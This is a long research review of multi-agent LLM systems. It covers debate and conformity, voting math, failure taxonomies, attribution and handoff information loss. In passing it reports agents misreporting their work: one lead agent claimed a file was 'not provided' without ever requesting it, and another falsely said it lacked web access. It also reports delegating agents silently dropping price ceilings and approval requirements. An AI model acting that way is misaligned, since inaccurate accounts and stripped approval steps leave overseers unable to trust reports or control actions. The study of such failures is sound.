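On most debate benchmarks, every agent has the complete question, so the group isn't missing any facts. The danger is that an agent with a right answer abandons it after reading a bad argument. To measure this, researchers have to separate the answer changes caused by the argument from those that would have happened anyway.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. On those, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with the peers' answers, and with their answers and reasons. With no peer information, agents changed their answers in 37 percent of cases. The figure is high partly because the agents were unsure about these questions, and because being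 asked to reconsider encourages change. A study that counted every change after a debate as persuasion would greatly overstate the influence of peers.

Agents changed 46.9 percent of their answers after reading their peers' answers, and 50.6 percent when they also read their peers' reasons. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42.2 percent with self-reflection to 45.9 percent with full reasons. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time with either method. Switching from self-reflection to full reasons made the majority vote right on 107 questions it had gotten wrong and wrong on 107 it had gotten right, and used 57 percent more tokens. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer under self-reflection and after seeing its peers' answers, but changed it to a peer's answer after reading the reasons. Of these changes, 146 were from wrong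 to right, 166 from right to wrong and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

Hao and colleagues then tested what giving reasons adds to a peer's influence. They told an agent that it had previously given the right answer, and showed it one peer that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer, depending on what the peer wrote.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
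|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that does not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Comparing the last two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the argument, because both include a passage that resembles reasoning. Models gave in more often when the passage was about the question, by 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. The wrong arguments were also about 100 tokens longer than the general text, so length may account for some of this difference. General text had no consistent effect compared with a bare claim, making GPT-4o more likely to give in but DeepSeek less likely.

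The researchers chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to move from a right answer to a wrong one, so these percentages don't measure how often agents give in during an ordinary debate. This selection may also make GPT-4o seem easier to persuade than the other two models. The experiment didn't separate arguments that contain a false statement from arguments that leave something out, like the checker's case for moving the database. The second kind could be harder to resist, since an agent that checks every sentence will find no error.

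Agents may also write weak reasons because they have already made up their minds. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer in a debate, this forced answer already matched the new one 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent for changes made in self-reflection. The gap between debate and self-reflection was 17 points for a Llama model and 36 for a Gemma model. Much of the reasoning written after a change therefore seems to justify a choice the agent has already made, and the other agents read that justification as an argument in the next round.

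The same study tested the reasoning and the final answer in peers' messages separately. Reasoning with the answer removed shifted Qwen's preference more than twice as far as the answer alone did, but the two are hard to separate completely because an argument usually makes its conclusion clear. All three models also gave more weight to a peer described as having a good track record than to one described as having a poor one, and this had a larger effect than describing the peer as a professor.

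### Debate compared with simpler methods

Several studies have found that debate is little better than simpler methods when all the agents have the same question and no private facts. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared their votes before and after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, all ten combinations of models did worse after debate. On general knowledge questions, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent. On school mathematics, six of the ten combinations improved. One likely reason for the difference is that agents can check a calculation step by step but have less to check in a common-sense question. The instructions may also have encouraged agreement by describing the other agents' reasoning as "additional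 advice".

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of a small model and included a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic problems, teams of Qwen2.5-7B got 58.8 percent right after debate, 61.0 percent after self-reflection and 63.2 percent after reading the unrelated reasoning. Teams of Ministral-3-8B got 20.7 percent right after debate and 48.3 percent after self-reflection. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer on 53 percent of the problems, so the teams often discarded a correct answer. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-reflection.

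In these debates, each agent saw its peers' reasoning shortened to at most about 140 tokens. Cutting off an argument before its last steps could make a right answer look unsupported, and this may have contributed to Ministral's poor result. The differences for the third model, Llama-3.1-8B, were too small to rule out chance. All the models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

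### Why agreement can mislead

A person who receives a recommendation from three agents may take their agreement as three separate pieces of support. That is reasonable if the agents worked independently, but debate makes their mistakes more alike. Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent voters a group of three is worth with the formula

*n*ₑ = 3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* measures how closely the agents' successes and failures coincide. If they fail independently, *ρ* is 0 and the group is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and the group is worth one.

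After 12 rounds of debate on questions that had first divided the agents, groups of three were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 with self-reflection. In the shorter main experiment, three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the first vote by about one percentage point for two models, and by a smaller, uncertain amount for the third. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often with debate than with self-reflection. When a group started split two to one and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

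If an orchestrator is told only the final answer and that everyone agreed, it cannot tell whether three agents found the same evidence or two of them kept pressing the third until it agreed. In the database example, the dissenter might have been the only agent that had read the log. Including the agents' first answers and reasons in the handoff would preserve that information, although the next agent would have to read more.

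### The argument that debate does not improve beliefs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for why voting accounts for most of the improvement credited to debate. In its model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, itself included, that chose it.

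Let *a* be the weight on the right answer, *A* the total weight and *p* = *a* ÷ *A* the chance of answering correctly. If *N* agents answer and *c* of them are right, the new chance is

*p*′ = (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*A* + *N*).

When all the agents start with the same weights, the expected number of right answers is *Np*. Since *a* = *Ap*, the expected value of *p*′ is

(*Ap* + *Np*) ÷ (*A* + *N*) = *p*.

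During debate, a group's confidence in the right answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Debate can make a particular group more or less confident, but these changes cancel out on average.

Suppose five agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. After a round of debate, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If all five answer correctly, each agent's chance of being right in the next round rises to 80 percent. If only one does, it falls to 40 percent. Averaged over all outcomes, the chance stays at 60 percent. A majority vote on the first answers is right about 68 percent of the time, but a vote after one round of debate is right only about 67 percent of the time, because the agents have all reacted to the same set of answers and are more likely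 to be wrong together.

The result depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. Agents count one another's answers without assessing the reasons, so a correct proof has the same effect as a lucky guess. They also start with the same beliefs and learn nothing new about the question. These assumptions fail in a hidden-profile task, where a peer's message can contain a fact that the reader lacks. If one agent reports that a dam is about to open, the others gain evidence as well as another vote. Choi and colleagues improved debate by making correct responses more influential, which breaks the symmetry that their proof relies on.

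The experiments mostly fit the theory. Across seven tests, five Qwen2.5-7B agents averaged 76.9 percent by voting and 73.8 percent with the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. One simple arithmetic test accounts for all of Qwen's gap. On the other six, voting and the best form of debate both averaged about 73 percent. These results support the view that debate added little, but not that it generally did harm.

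### When peers do help

Agents also learn from one another. In the study by Hao and colleagues, when at least one peer had the right answer, agents were more likely to make a helpful change than a harmful one. Among agents that read full reasons, 40.4 percent of those that started wrong switched to the right answer and 32.1 percent of those that started right switched to a wrong one, after adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer. But about half of the agents that were wrong and had kept their answer in self-reflection had no peer with the right answer.

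A single correct peer often isn't enough to lead an agent to the right answer. When the researchers controlled what four peers answered, the agent was right 5.6 percent of the time if none of them was correct, 14.0 percent if one was, 61.2 percent if two were and 89.2 percent if three were. If only one agent in a group had read the backup log, it would be in the position of that one correct peer. It could persuade the others more often than these figures suggest if it quoted the log, because they could then see why it disagreed.

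The strongest results in favour of debate come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which some characters tell the truth, some lie and one may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their view of each before moving on. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17.3 to 69.3 percent with four characters and from 3.3 to 36.0 percent with eight. The comparison lacks a self-reflection control, so some of the gain may come from reworking the puzzle step by step. The system could also call on a stronger model to break ties.

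Even so, puzzles of this kind suit debate well. Every agent has the complete set of statements, so it can check a peer's argument against them and show that the argument fails if it ignores one. Models differed widely in whether they did this. When they were part of a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents switched to the right answer 34.4 percent of the time and GPT-5-mini agents 30.0 percent, but in one team Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents did so only 3.6 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found that these rare reversals contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change.

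### Debate before a judge

In another form of debate, two agents argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers first proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, since each side has a reason to expose what the other conceals. In the database example, one agent would argue for moving tonight and the other for waiting. If both had the full record, the second would look for the strongest reason to wait, find the failed backup that the checker's report left out, and quote the log to the judge.

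The best-known evidence for debate comes from a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which Wynn and colleagues cite. Two debaters could see a passage that was hidden from the judge, and argued for different answers to a question about it. Judge models chose the right answer 76 percent of the time when they had a debate to read and 48 percent when they did not. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 percent. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the passage. This setup is close to what a reader of an agent's report needs, but the study measured how often judges were right, not how often one debater exposed an omission by the other.

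Later results show that the outcome of a debate depends heavily on its set-up. In a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and Khanna, also described by Wynn and colleagues, one agent calmly gave a true answer to a factual question and another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. A judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. The debate had only one round, so the truthful agent could not reply.

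Discussion among the judges does not seem to help. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three small models decided whether a solution was correct, then criticised and revised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every configuration tested. These judges had the reference answer and no opposing sides to compare, so the result has little bearing on whether an opponent can expose a missing fact.

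An agent assigned to argue the opposing side also needs access to the evidence. On HiddenBench, Li and colleagues told some agents to dissent but gave them no additional facts. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three original tasks from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, perhaps because it delayed agreement long enough for more facts to come out. Adding one dissenter lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. An opponent that had only the checker's report could argue that moving a database is always risky, but it could not tell the judge that last night's backup had failed.

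## Failures reported from multi-agent systems

In most experiments on omission, researchers plant a fact and check whether it survives, so the results can't show how often omissions make agent teams fail at ordinary tasks. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known count of such failures. They collected more than 1,600 traces (logs of what each agent wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 types.

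Human experts worked out the types of failure by reading about 150 traces. When several experts labelled the same traces, their agreement was *κ* = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled the whole collection. Some summaries, such as *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), wrongly attribute all the labels to human experts. The model matched the experts' labels 94 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that it can identify rare types of failure, because a model that never used a rare label would still be right about that label in nearly every trace.

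The table gives the shares, from the October 2025 version of the paper, for the types most likely to involve a missing fact.

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete | 8.2% |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
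| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |

The 14 shares add up to about 100 percent, so they seem to be shares of the labels, not of the failed runs. One run can have several labels, so if failed runs had three on average, withholding would affect about 2.5 percent of them. The withholding label was rare, but it appeared almost only in failed runs. In the paper's example, one agent had read what kind of username a phone app required but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and it gave up after several failed logins.

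Cemri and colleagues' six types of failure between agents add up to 32 percent of failures, and withholding makes up less than 3 percent of that share. Readers of two reports from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, can easily get the impression that withholding is more common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists communication failures between agents as one of six ways in which teams fail. The government-funded follow-up, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), names withholding as one of four forms of miscoordination between agents. It also cites a finding that miscoordination causes roughly one in three failures, which matches Cemri and colleagues' 32 percent.

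### Why so few failures are labelled as withholding

Omission may be a minor cause of failure, since teams can fail even when they have all the necessary facts. Meiklejohn describes an example from *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,620 runs on algorithmic tasks. The agents sent each other the right information but failed to combine it into an answer.

But annotators may also overlook omissions, because a repeated step or a wrong calculation appears in the trace and an omitted fact may not. To label a failure as withholding, an annotator has to notice that one agent had a fact, that another agent needed it, and that no message between them contained it. In the database example, an annotator would see an executor start the migration scripts without a usable backup, and could reasonably label this as an incomplete check. As Cemri and colleagues acknowledge, missing information can have several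 root causes.

Studies of failed runs also leave out every omission that happened to do no damage. If none of the scripts had harmed the data, the move would have succeeded and nobody would have examined the checker's report. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, similarly criticizes Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy and others like it for not covering failures that leave no crash, error or failed task.

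A failure label describes what a team visibly did, which may differ from what would have prevented the failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed debates. They found failures to recover from a mistake in 94.9 percent of them and faulty agreement in 83.4 percent. Of the design changes they compared, giving agents a search tool had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Raising the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. The agents in these debates lacked evidence because they had no search tool, not because another agent had left something out. Still, a team that agrees on a wrong answer because it lacks a fact will look, in the trace, like a team that agreed too early.

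### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Research on *failure attribution*, which tries to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure, gives some idea of how much people miss when they read traces. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by a counterfactual. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run *τ*′. The mistake at step *t* is decisive if

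*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The definition can include omissions, such as the one in the checker's report, but to find an omission, an annotator has to work out what was left out.

Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 agent teams, a collection called Who&When. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 did much worse. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since reported the best result on identifying the step, using a method that traces how each error affects later steps.

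The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from such logs. They recorded 220 new failures together with the agents' inputs and had GPT-4o look for the responsible step. It found the step in 17 percent of cases without the inputs and the description of the system, and still only 30 percent with the full trace. Trace readers therefore miss more causes when they can't see what an agent knew. But the inputs help with every kind of mistake, so the result doesn't show how many of the missed causes were omissions.

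Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents. Attribution was correct for 8 percent of the failures that began in the first third of a run and 52 percent of those that began in the last third. An omission in an early report may well be hard to find too, since its effects appear only when a later agent acts.

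Which agent gets the blame also depends on the rule for assigning it. Chen, Wang and colleagues assign a failure to a later agent if that agent was explicitly assigned to catch the mistake and didn't. If the company had told the planner to confirm that a backup existed, the same lost fact would count as the planner's failure to check, and the statistics would not include the checker's omission.

Experts disagree even when they follow the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs, and they differed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. One expert may think a report should have mentioned a fact, while another thinks its reader should have asked. In, Kim and colleagues conclude that models score poorly on Who&When largely because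 it accepts only one right answer.

*MASIF* (2026) reports an audit in which people rechecked traces and found 21 unlabeled failures in 11 of them. Two annotators independently found only five of the 21. Annotators agreed most when a trace contained explicit evidence, such as a badly formed command. All this makes it likely that the 0.85 percent is too low, but it can't give a better figure. That would require comparing the facts an agent had with what it wrote.

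### Comparing what agents read with what they report

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, made this comparison using legal work. In 11 tasks, agents had to read a folder of documents about a company and write a report on its red flags. The researchers changed a recurring number, such as the company's revenue, in some documents but not others, which produced 73 contradictions. They then followed both versions of each number from the documents to the final report.

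GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice in each of three ways: as a single agent, as a lead agent that could use workers, and as a lead agent that had to leave all the reading to workers, each with a separate part of the folder. Spending was about equal. The table gives averages over the three models.

| | Single agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
|---|---|---|---|
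| Agents read both numbers | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Lead agent had both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the contradiction | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams that had to use workers read the most but flagged the least. Most of the loss came at the handoff, where workers passed on both numbers for only 35.2 percent of the pairs they had collectively read.

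Teams flagged fewer contradictions than single agents only when the two conflicting numbers had gone to different workers. In those cases, teams flagged 10.0 percent of the contradictions and single agents 18.9 percent. When one worker had read both numbers, teams flagged 34.2 percent and single agents 22.5 percent. A worker that has seen only one revenue figure has no reason to think it is disputed, and an annotator who read the worker's summary would find nothing wrong with it.

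Single agents, which had no handoff, also flagged only about a third of the pairs they had read. By a rough calculation, teams that had to use workers flagged about half of the pairs that reached the lead agent. This comparison favors the teams, because a worker that reports both numbers has probably noticed that they differ. Still, it suggests that failing to use a fact is as real a problem as failing to pass it on, which somewhat supports the view that omission isn't the main cause.

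The study doesn't measure how often omissions cause failures in general. The researchers planted the contradictions, tested smaller models from each company, and barred the lead agent from the documents in the condition with the largest loss. But agents omitted something relevant in nearly two thirds of the cases where they could have, which makes it hard to take the 0.85 percent figure literally.

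*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) also checked agents' claims against what had happened. It studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and had private files. In one antitrust case, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had the file. A reader of the final report would blame whoever was supposed to supply the document. Agents also changed instructions when they delegated work, dropping price ceilings or the need for approval.

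No agent in these runs reopened a source to check another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly said that it had no web access, the others accepted this and stopped trying. A fact left out of a message therefore came back into the work only by luck or because of the system's design. The researchers created the scenarios to expose failures at these boundaries, so the runs can't show how common each kind of failure is elsewhere.

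### Evidence lost before an agent reads it

A model can also lack a fact because the software around it removed the fact before the model received it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, using their own system, where agents look for the cause of a computer fault in records of what the operating system did. They define five boundaries along the path the evidence takes.

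| Boundary | What happened there |
|---|---|
| From a tool to the model | The software cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%) because they were too long |
| From the model to its work | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly their limit on steps |
| From one turn to the next | Keeping 150,000 characters of history instead of 80,000 raised use from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens |
| From a worker to the final writer | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
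| From one run to the next | The system kept nothing, by design |

Only truncated tool results and missing transfers destroyed existing evidence. The step limit prevented work from being done, and the figures for history show overhead rather than lost evidence. When a worker passed on nothing, the final writer assumed it had found nothing, although the worker might have computed an answer without recording it.

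The software deleted everything past a fixed number of characters in each tool result. Because the tools always listed their fields in the same order, the cuts removed some facts almost every time and others almost never. In the results that the software cut, one list of containers (isolated programs running on the machine) reached the model in 99.3 percent of calls and another in 4.7 percent. Faults that started a new process appeared in the list that usually reached the model, and the agents identified 40 to 55 of 60, depending on the application. Faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the list that was usually cut, and the agents identified 0 to 24 of 60. A larger context window would not have helped, because the largest prompt in all 720 runs filled less than 6 percent of it.

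The faults might also differ in difficulty, so this pattern doesn't prove that the cuts caused the wrong answers. To test this, the researchers repaired the system and then put the cuts back. With faults that started a new process, the agents named the right culprit in 14 of 15 runs without the cuts and 15 of 15 with them, but the cuts raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. The researchers then reversed the order of the fields so that the culprit's own list disappeared. They had predicted that accuracy would fall, but it stayed at 15 of 15, though the agents now needed 76 calls. The culprit was the busiest process on the machine, so it still came near the top of every table the agents calculated.

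One fault, in a recording from a real system of 21 containers, had no such second clue. The agents were right about it in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired software and 0 of 5 with the cuts, which is too few runs to rule out chance. Together, the results suggest that agents often compensate for missing evidence with extra work, and that omissions do harm when the omitted fact was recorded nowhere else. If so, omissions could be far more common than the failures they cause.

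Annotators are especially likely to miss this kind of loss. An ordinary log contains what the model received, so it also lacks any fact the software deleted beforehand. To someone reading it, the agent would seem to have looked at a list of containers and blamed the wrong one through bad reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues could measure the loss because their system stored both the complete tool results and the shortened ones. They tested one system in one field, but two of the seven agent frameworks whose code they examined also cut tool output by position, regardless of its structure.

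### What developers report, and when more agents help

Companies that build agents have described similar problems. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's own research test, but that short instructions left subagents without the context they needed. In one case, a subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both researched 2025 supply chains.

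Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, drew the opposite conclusion the same month in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, by Walden Yan. Yan imagines two subagents building parts of a simple game about a flying bird. One makes a background in the style of a different game and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it, because neither knows what the other has decided. Yan advised sharing complete traces instead of single messages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out that Anthropic's later guidance still has subagents return condensed summaries. The two companies had different work in mind, and research divides into separate searches more easily than a program divides into separate parts. Neither account includes data on how often the failures occurred.

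In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues tested when a team of agents is worth using. The first version, from December 2025, covers 180 combinations of model, task and team design. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at the same time, teams with a central coordinator did 80.9 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. These results fit the comparisons at equal budgets, in which a single agent usually matched or beat a team on questions that required linking several facts.

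The legal tasks belong to both groups because workers can read separate documents at the same time, but finding a contradiction requires comparing two numbers. When Claude Haiku 5.5 worked alone, it read both numbers in only 21.2 percent of cases and flagged 15.8 percent of the contradictions. When it could choose whether to use workers, it used them in every run and flagged 30.1 percent. When the lead agent could no longer open the documents itself, the workers read both numbers more often than before, in 65.8 percent of cases, but the final reports flagged only 17.8 percent of the contradictions.

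## Ways to keep decisive facts in the handoff

Researchers have tried fixes at every point between the first agent's record and the next agent's decision. Which fix helps depends on whether the writer left the decisive fact out, described it too mildly, or never worked it out.

### Giving the writer the record

Many systems write each summary from the previous one. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working context and showing it to whoever writes the next note. Showing the record recovered most of the handoff loss on the two strongest models' worst worlds. Across all 29 worlds where Liu tried it with gpt-6-astra, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost.

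Liu counts the cost as storage, but the writer also has more to read. Suppose each session adds 50,000 tokens to the record. Ten writers that each read only the previous note and the latest session read about 500,000 tokens in total. Ten writers that each read everything so far read

50,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2,750,000 tokens.

After 20 sessions, the record would fill a million-token context window, and summarisers already miss most instructions in histories of 100,000 tokens.

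This repair suits the four-second backup, where an agent can see a problem only by comparing several nights' logs. It doesn't help with facts that no agent recorded, such as the contents of an unopened log.

### Fixed fields in the message

A form with named fields prompts the writer for things that a summary tends to lose. In the database example, the checker could have filled in this one:

- Status: stop, do not start the move
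- Missing: a successful backup (last night's failed)
- Who can supply it: the database administrator
- Allowed meanwhile: preparing the new server
- Source: nightly backup log
- Open question: why the backup failed

Sun and colleagues tested the first four of these fields. When a model summarised a condition several times over, 86.1 percent of the notes lost or weakened the instruction to stop, and 88.9 percent lost or weakened the statement of who was responsible. When the model kept the fields while shortening the text, the figures were 9.7 and 22.2 percent.

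*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared structured lists with prose summaries of the same length. In each of its 739 invented tasks, one agent stops partway and another takes over. For example, the first agent may already have changed the address on an order, leaving only the final report to write. GPT-4.1 condensed the history into either a prose summary or a structured list of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. GPT-5.4 then took over and met every requirement in 42.8 percent of tasks with the summary, 52.1 percent with the structured list and 57.9 percent with the full history.

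The comparison gave the structured lists a slight advantage because the researchers cut some of the summaries to fit the length limit and, on some tasks, told only the writer of the list which fields the final report would need. On 429 tasks with neither difference, the average share of requirements met was still 3.0 percentage points higher with the list.

The benefit also depended on the model and the scoring. All six models that took over work fully completed more tasks with a structured list than with an excerpt of the recent conversation. When the researchers also required models to report an order's status correctly, five of the six did worse with the list than with the excerpt, although most of those differences could be due to chance.

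A heading that marks instructions as still in effect can help the reader follow them. In an experiment from *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a memory system listed a user's lasting instructions under a header stating that they "remain in force". The assistant then met 18 of 19 constraints, compared with 10 of 19 before the change and 8 of 20 with a generic summary. On harder scenarios it met 15 of 19, compared with 8 of 19 before the change and 12 of 18 with the generic summary. The samples were small, and the header did not improve results on two other sets of tasks.

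Software can fill in some handoff fields automatically. For the structured notes in *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki had a program copy the changed files and the latest test command from the logs, so the writing agent couldn't omit them. For all three models, though, the share of tasks solved with these notes was within about one percentage point of the share solved with free-form summaries.

A writer can't fill in a field with a conclusion they haven't reached, which may be why Liu's ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points didn't help. A form can also lack a field for the decisive fact. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, the agent that runs the simulation receives a plan in a fixed format but not the original problem specification. Each step of the plan must therefore contain everything the agent needs, and an engineer approves the plan first. Someone also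 has to keep the fields up to date. If the administrator completes a new backup at 20:00 and nobody changes the status, the form will block a move that has become safe.

### References to the originals

An agent can give a document's location in its note instead of retelling the contents. In *ReasModel* (2026), a system of agents for mathematical modelling, each agent leaves its files in a shared workspace and writes an index listing where they are and which ones the next agent should read. This keeps the handoff short without discarding the details.

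*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system called DeLM. Its agents post short entries to a shared log and label each one as a finding, a failed approach or a completed piece of work. Findings and failures have fields for their evidence and for when they apply. An agent can attach files, which the others open only when they need them.

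On ten long computer tasks, two DeLM agents running on GPT-6 Astra scored 85.0 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for OpenAI's Codex with the same model. They cost $13.65 per task, compared with $9.01 for Codex. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attached files, because DeLM also divides the work through a shared queue. With four agents, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Each agent relied more on parts that others had built, so a defect in one shared result could spoil several answers.

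Li, Maeda and colleagues provide more direct evidence that references help. In the 259 coding tasks where the first agent had come across relevant files, structured notes kept 93.0 percent of those files' paths on average, while excerpts of the recent conversation kept 12.6 percent. Across all 300 coding tasks, GPT-5.4's score for identifying the relevant lines of code rose from 0.075 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1.

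A reference helps only if the receiving agent opens it, and in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no agent reopened a source to check another's factual claim. A planner is more likely to open a file listed as "backup log, last night's job failed" than one listed under "supporting files". But an agent that overlooks a fact when writing a summary may also overlook it when writing an index.

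### Questions and checks by the reader

A reader that notices a gap can ask about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a "query" among eight basic types of message between agents, adapted from an older standard for software agents. The planner could send the checker a query such as "When did the last successful backup finish?" To answer it, the system must be able to resume the checker or give the checker's record to another agent.

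Asking first worked well in Chu and Shen's experiment, but the agent there already knew which error code to look up. The planner has to think of backups before it can ask about them, and agents rarely ask about a missing constraint.

With a routine check, the reader looks up the facts that make a hard-to-undo step safe before taking it, even if the handoff seems complete. The executor, for example, would find a usable backup before closing the database. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a permission lookup stopped the forbidden actions but didn't fix the notes, so every later reader would need to make the same check.

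An agent can have accurate information and still act wrongly. Li, Maeda and colleagues examined 114 runs in which a structured note recorded that an address update was complete. In two of them, the agent made the update again.

### Passing the full record or a model's internal state

The simplest way to avoid a bad summary is to pass on the complete log instead. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, this raised the median length of the opening prompt to 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. Agents with the log then needed fewer steps, which sometimes made up for the extra reading. The table shows the median number of prompt tokens over the whole task.

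| Second agent | Files only | Files and summary | Files and full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,630,000 | 602,000 | 811,000 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 738,000 | 319,000 | 300,000 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 3,940,000 | 2,300,000 | 1,660,000 |

The log cost more than a summary for Qwen, slightly less for Gemma and much less for Devstral. But the largest opening prompt with a log had 471,000 characters, and longer jobs would produce larger prompts.

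A full record can also mislead its reader. According to *ReasModel*, an agent that receives another agent's complete reasoning may mistake an idea the other agent was only considering for its final decision. Length is a bigger problem for people, who need about an hour to read 87,000 characters of ordinary prose. Salesforce's Agentforce gives the complete thread to an employee who takes over an email conversation, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* describes no check that the employee has understood it.

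Agents could also share the numbers that a model computes while it reads. For each token, a typical language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values in every layer and uses them when it writes later text. A second copy of the model that received these numbers could continue as if it had read the record itself, so no writer would have to choose what to include. But reading the full text would put the copy in much the same state, so sharing the numbers mainly saves reading time and doesn't solve the problems of a long context.

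These internal states are also very large. Take a model with 64 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each key or value and two bytes per number. Each token then takes

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes.

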